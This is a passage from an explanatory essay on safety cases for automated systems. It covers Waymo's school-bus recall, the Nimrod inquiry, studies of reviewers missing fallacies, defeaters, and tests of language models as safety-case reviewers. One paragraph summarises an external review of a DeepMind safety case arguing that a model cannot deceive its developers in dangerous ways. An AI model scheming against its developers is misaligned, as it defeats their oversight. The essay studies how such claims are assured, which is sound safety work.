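Waymo had something like this indicator. It found the first known violation through its own field monitoring, and an increase in such events led its engineers to the cause in October. On 30 October, 38 days after that violation, it decided to issue the fix. An indicator can show that a claim may not hold, but someone must also decide in advance what the fleet will do until the problem is fixed. Koopman asks what criteria should make a company stop operating in such circumstances. The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

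The count also has to include failures that the car's own software does not recognise. If the software misses a stop arm, it may not record that the car encountered a stopped bus. Austin had an independent source because its school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. Koopman gives this as the main reason most reports came from Austin, and notes that those from Atlanta depended on observers who happened to see the cars. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents. Waymo's cars may have driven better there, or fewer people may have been able to observe violations.

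### A recall as a re-examination

No federal authority in the United States approves an automated driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate the vehicles later. A recall is therefore often the first time anyone outside the company formally examines a particular fault. A recall is narrower than EASA's required re-examination of older air traffic equipment, which applies whether or not the equipment has failed.

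Waymo's software recall required no workshop visits because the company owned all 3,067 cars and had already updated them when it filed. The filing describes the fault, its cause, the affected software versions and the remedy, but Waymo did not have to show that the broader safety claim was true again. The update corrected one particular mistake, in which a car moved off because it seemed to be in the way. A child's safety depends on the broader claim that the car will stay stopped, whatever might cause it to move. The remote assistant's wrong answer also led a car to move when it should have stayed stopped.

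A more thorough re-examination would start from that claim. Waymo would look for every way a car could pass a stopped bus, including on advice from remote staff, and test each one. After the fix, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, under the same software and procedures, to show with 95% confidence that cars leave early in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. A period without citations is weaker evidence, because police issue a citation only if somebody records the violation and reports it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

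NHTSA can request this kind of evidence through its query. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and the query could lead to another recall. NHTSA opened the query 354 days after Waymo finished installing the fix. If Waymo had agreed to report an indicator every month, with the recall reopening automatically above a set limit, NHTSA could have acted when the indicator first exceeded that limit.

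Later recalls suggest that a re-examination should also look for similar faults elsewhere. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo states that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases through "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". As with the school bus fault, a sensible rule could override a more important one. An assessor who had seen the earlier fault as a case of conflicting priorities might have checked for others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop. Waymo began that recall with an interim remedy, so it acknowledged from the start that its work was unfinished.

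### A good average and a repeated fault

Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers, 91% fewer causing serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which is also a reduction of about 92%.

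Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers have to use crashes per mile, on similar roads and with the same definition of a crash. Raw totals can be misleading because human drivers cover far more miles. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, and the city recorded only two involving a self-driving car, according to Texas Tribune (2026). The newspaper found a higher figure for self-driving cars in federal data, though still fewer than two dozen.

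Even if Waymo's figures are right, its cars could be worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 60 pedestrians over a certain distance and Waymo's cars injure five. Each group meets 10,000 stopped school buses over that distance, and human drivers illegally pass 100 of them while Waymo's cars pass 1,000. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, the expected totals are 60.01 injuries for human drivers and 5.1 for Waymo. Waymo would have about a twelfth as many injuries despite being ten times as dangerous around school buses.

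The average hardly changes because encounters with stopped buses are rare and most violations injure nobody. It would change more if the cars spent more time near schools. With 100 times as many bus encounters, the totals would be 61 for human drivers and 15 for Waymo. Waymo's advantage would fall from a factor of almost 12 to about four. As with the rare aircraft type in the conflict-warning example, a good record in one mix of traffic does not fully carry over to another.

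Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident in Austin. But Koopman reports that only 2% of drivers caught by Austin's cameras do it again, while Waymo's cars kept doing so. He argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. That comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, roughly as much as 8,000 people driving 13,000 miles a year each. A violation rate per bus encounter would be fairer. Still, the cars run the same software, so a fault in one is probably in thousands of them, and a correct fix can remove it from them all.

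Waymo could reasonably argue that suspending its service would put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who have more crashes. The union safety officer raised a similar concern that closing a railway would send passengers onto more dangerous roads. This argument is much weaker against a limited restriction while engineers investigate than against taking the whole fleet off the road for months. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking data to keep the cars away from school buses. Either measure would have preserved most of the benefit Waymo claims for its cars.

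## Whether reviewers find the errors in safety cases

After each of the road accidents, it was easy to name a question that a safety case should have answered, such as how a car knows that nobody is underneath it. A safety case protects people only if its authors or reviewers ask such questions beforehand. The best-documented failure to ask them involved a military aircraft that contained no machine learning.

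### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

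BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes how all three failed to catch the fatal hazard. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, but gave the others the impression that it had completed the task. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

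A reviewer could have found this error without special skill, because the reports recorded that the assessment of H73 was unfinished. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They were relying on service history without the checks that such an argument needs. BAE's predecessor had permanently fitted the refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the earlier years of flying were evidence about a different configuration of the aircraft.

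The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft every day had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He added that railways had had the same trouble. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove train crash inquiry described safety cases written by outside consultants, and auditors who followed paper trails but seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

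Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, make them shorter, involve operators, and call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The review led to the creation of an independent Military Aviation Authority, according to the UK defence procurement body DE&S. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

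His claim that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, since the hazard was already on the list. But it is a judgement about one accident, made afterwards, and it doesn't show how often competent reviewers miss errors.

### Two reviewers, three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. After analysing accidents, including one partly caused by the failure of a low-altitude warning system, they suspected that such reasoning was common. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers could follow without specialist knowledge. One concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, another was a preliminary study of a safety case for the whole of that airspace, and the third concerned a store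 for radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted what they thought was wrong, and then agreed on which notes described real fallacies. They dropped one of Reviewer A's three objections to the waste store argument.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
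| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In many of the fallacies, the evidence did not bear on the claim. In the vertical separation case, four statements supported the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. In the whole-airspace case, the argument for safety everywhere relied on safety in each region and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

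The small overlap between the reviewers is more worrying than the totals. In the vertical separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same faulty inference repeated, and Reviewer A stopped recording it after the first few instances. Counting that inference once leaves 15 different problems, only one of which both reviewers found. They mostly agreed after comparing notes, so each had missed problems that he could recognise when shown them.

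The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, Reviewer A found four of Reviewer B's eight fallacies, or half. If the ten fallacies A found were also half of the total, there were about 20, and both reviewers missed six. The estimate assumes the two worked independently and all the fallacies were equally easy to spot. Some were surely harder, and both reviewers would tend to miss those, so the real number may be higher.

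This was a survey, not a controlled experiment. Nobody knew in advance how many errors the arguments contained, and the only two reviewers both belonged to the research team. They judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems. For the air traffic cases they read mainly the diagrams, so some of the evidence they thought was missing may have been in the accompanying text. An assessor who knew air traffic control might have dismissed some of their objections and raised others. Still, the results are a good reason to give a safety case to more than one reviewer and to have them write down their doubts before they discuss it.

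*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports similar findings for a different sort of safety case, an argument that a general-purpose AI model lacks the ability to deceive its developers in dangerous ways. Each member of the outside review team first read the argument alone and listed doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the points the team developed over the next six weeks, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted problems faster. The structured review left out a few significant doubts from the first reading, including one about the assumption that a model either has the ability or lacks it completely.

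### Little evidence about the method itself

NASA has sponsored several studies of whether assurance cases, which include safety cases, achieve what people expect of them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) classified twelve examples from different industries and reviewed ways of evaluating such cases. In a second report (2017), they asked what it would mean for an assurance case to "work" and collected seven claims that people make for the method, such as that it is more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and organises information better.

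The answers came from publications and from interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, write that the publications included very little systematic testing. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak, although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. Other studies have the same limitation. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) drew on interviews and a survey with nine practitioners with 6 to 25 years of experience. Practitioners can explain what they find useful, but they usually don't know when they have missed an error.

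In 2020, M. S. Graydon tried to turn the general claims into testable hypotheses. Each would state that one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues find the hypotheses useful but object that they leave out the type of system and the setting. A detailed argument may add little for an ordinary braking program but a great deal for an aircraft that taxis itself.

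Prescriptive standards, which some critics propose as a replacement for safety cases, are not much better supported by evidence. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* observes that software in aviation and similar industries has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards are the reason. The record could be due as much to cautious engineers and experienced companies. Lack of evidence is therefore a weak argument for replacing safety cases with standards, though it is a fair reason to distrust anyone who is sure that either works.

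### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice favourable evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues reject some common criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project, but consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Haddon-Cave warns similarly about the diagrams used to set out safety arguments. The top box already states that the system is safe, and a large diagram can look convincing whatever its boxes contain.

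An invented example shows why it matters whether people look for evidence that a system is safe or evidence that it is unsafe. An assessor initially thinks that a detector is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Its developers look for favourable test results, which they would find 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were unsafe. Finding such results should raise the assessor's confidence that the detector is safe only from 50% to 54%, because the developers would probably have found them even if it were unsafe.

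If a team instead looks for dangerous faults and finds none, the assessor's confidence should be

P(safe | nothing found) = 1 / (2 − s),

where s is the probability that the team would find a fault in an unsafe detector, and a safe detector never produces a false alarm. With s = 0.8, confidence rises to 83%. With s = 0.5 it reaches 67%, and if the team never finds anything, it stays at 50%. Looking for faults is the better strategy, but how much better depends on how good people are at it.

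Eliminative argumentation is a method of building a safety case by listing the possible defeaters of each claim and eliminating them one by one, gaining confidence in the claim with each elimination. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not establish the claim, which may still be true.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also makes the search for defeaters part of the safety case. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) considers how much confidence such a case justifies. It examines the strength of the positive argument, the doubts people have raised and the answers to them, and the doubts that remain, which should all be minor. The method also calls for a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which is difficult to provide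 for a neural network.

Other researchers have proposed combining the doubts into a single probability that the top claim is true. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such proposals (Rushby, 2017). A single figure would be convenient for a regulator, but it could not account for a hazard that nobody had thought of.

None of this removes the bias completely. Developers who write their own defeaters can choose ones they know how to answer. They can also dismiss a good one, as Cruise employees might have done with the pedestrian impact they called an "insane hypothetical". Challenging an argument takes a different skill from building one, and Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's complaint that the people involved too often lack it. The method is therefore strongest when someone outside the development team has enough time and authority to keep a doubt open.

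### A detector and three doubts

Suppose a railway wants to use a learned detector and claims that it misses fewer than 1% of people on the track within 200 metres in daylight. As evidence, the developer reports 12 misses in 3,000 test encounters, a rate of 0.4%. That is enough tests to support the claim if the test encounters resemble real ones. A reviewer raises three defeaters.

| Doubt | Type | What the developer does | Result |
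|---|---|---|---|
| The same people may appear in the training and test data | Undercutting | Checks the recording logs and finds nobody in both | Answered |
| Only 20 encounters involved someone in orange work clothing | Undercutting | Tests 299 more such encounters and finds no misses | Answered |
| The detector may miss people who are crouching or lying down | Rebutting | Tests 40 such encounters and finds 6 misses | Stands |

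The second doubt was serious even if the detector had found all 20 workers. Twenty successes show with 95% confidence only that the detector's miss rate for workers is below about 14%. The extra tests lower that limit to 1%. Raising a doubt like this might have exposed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker.

The third doubt was right, at least for that group, because the detector missed six of 40, or 15%. The developer could retrain and retest the detector. It could also restrict the claim to people who are standing, but the railway would then need another way to protect anyone who has fallen on the track. Recording that such people are rare would complete the safety case on paper without reducing the danger to them.

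*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a standard form for recording such a doubt. The form has spaces for the claim affected, the reason for the doubt, who raised it and with what expertise, when and where it applies, how the developer has responded, and what risk remains. A form like this would have been useful on the Nimrod, where the open hazards were easy to overlook at the handover, though it would not have ensured that QinetiQ read them.

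Reviewers still have to decide when a doubt has been answered well enough. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list evidence that could answer many doubts about learned components, such as evidence that the data are representative and that the model handles unseen and disturbed inputs. Their report for NASA concerns aircraft, but the same doubts arise with ground systems. They expressly leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger.

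### Language models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Reviewers of a case that long may check the presentation and never assess the argument. A language model can read all of it quickly, and several groups have tried using one to find defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reported early results for two systems, in which models found both defeaters that experts already knew and plausible new ones.

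The clearest figures come from *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), which tested a language model on small arguments drawn as diagrams. The model found nearly all the structural defects the researchers inserted, such as a claim that indirectly supported itself. But it also objected to 11 of 112 correct arguments, a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. It gave different verdicts on 6.2% of the arguments when asked the same question three times.

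The model sometimes mistook exceptions, which are premises that block a conclusion, for support. That would be a problem in a tool for finding defeaters, which also block conclusions. Judging by the percentages, the model wrongly objected to 8 of 58 arguments with exceptions and 3 of 54 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

If an assessor divided a safety case into 50 small arguments, two of them defective, a model with these rates would find both defects and raise about five false alarms, so roughly 70% of its objections would be wrong. An engineer could probably dismiss the five false alarms in an afternoon, which would be worthwhile to find two real errors. But engineers who got used to dismissing objections might also dismiss correct ones.

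These structural defects were also the easiest errors to find. Each argument had three to ten elements, and a conventional program could detect the same classes of defect about a thousand times faster and without false alarms. A useful test would check whether a model notices errors of meaning, such as the changed limit in SMIRK's safety case, but the experiment did not cover these.

Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to real reviewing, giving four models complete assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing, with instructions based on the review criteria in a widely used standard. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems but also invented others, and some of their comments were too general to help. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, so the scores do not show what share of the errors each model found.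 All four models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may do better, but measuring the improvement would require a test with known errors.

It is also hard to say what a good defeater is. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 defeaters that a model had written for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the machinery that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. One defeater, which would fit almost any learned component, objected that it was uncertain how effective the car's learned radar system was because nobody had analysed its internal workings. It got full marks for the reason but 0 for location because it did not refer to a specific claim.

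Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the experts agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for the reasons behind the cruise-control defeaters, where the experts gave the same score 56% of the time but would have done so 57% of the time by chance, because both gave mostly top marks.

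Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training a program to score defeaters, using only those the experts had agreed on. It reproduced the expert scores fairly well, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.84. This makes the scoring more consistent but not more correct, because the program learned from the same two experts and had no independent record of which defeaters pointed to real dangers.

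*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a similar limitation. It used language models to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold in a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The estimates hardly varied between runs, but the models rated all but one of the defeaters as highly likely, so the ratings are little help in deciding which to investigate first.

According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon found in 2025 that researchers had started to use "defeater" for hazards and failures in general, as well as for flaws in an argument, and suggested that a general search for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis. Yu and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman concluded in the same year that it was too early to say whether language models can do assurance work. For now, it is sensible to use them only as extra readers whose objections somebody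 must check. Even a mediocre extra reader could be worth having, because the findings of Greenwell's two reviewers overlapped so little, provided that it makes different mistakes from the human reviewers.

### What would show that assurance reduces harm

Habli and colleagues sketch a study that would follow systems into service, though no such study appears to exist. Some developers would write a structured safety case, some would keep a detailed hazard log, and some would produce the usual documents for aviation software. Researchers would first assess whether the engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, and then count safety events caused by software over five years.

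A trial of whether safety cases prevent serious events would have to be very large. Suppose that systems without a safety case have one serious event every 100 years of operation, and that a safety case halves the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, researchers would need to see about 68 events across two groups of equal size. That would take around 9,000 years of operation, or 1,800 systems followed for five years. Researchers would also have to decide at random which systems get a safety case, since organisations that choose to write good ones may be more careful in other ways. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to develop the same system twice, and in some industries regulators require a safety case anyway, so there would be no comparison group.

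Researchers could now run a smaller experiment by planting known errors in a real safety case for a learned component, such as an altered limit, an unfinished hazard assessment and a group of people missing from the test data. They could randomly assign reviewers to work alone, in pairs, with a list of defeaters or with a language model, and count the errors they find and the false objections they raise. This would show what share of the errors reviewers find, which the existing studies do not report, but it could not show what a company does after a reviewer objects.

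Researchers would have to watch real projects to find that out. Habli and colleagues consider such case studies more practical than experiments. Researchers could record, for example, whether engineers ever change a design because of something they found while writing the safety case, and whether an accident ever leads anyone to change the main structure of the argument.
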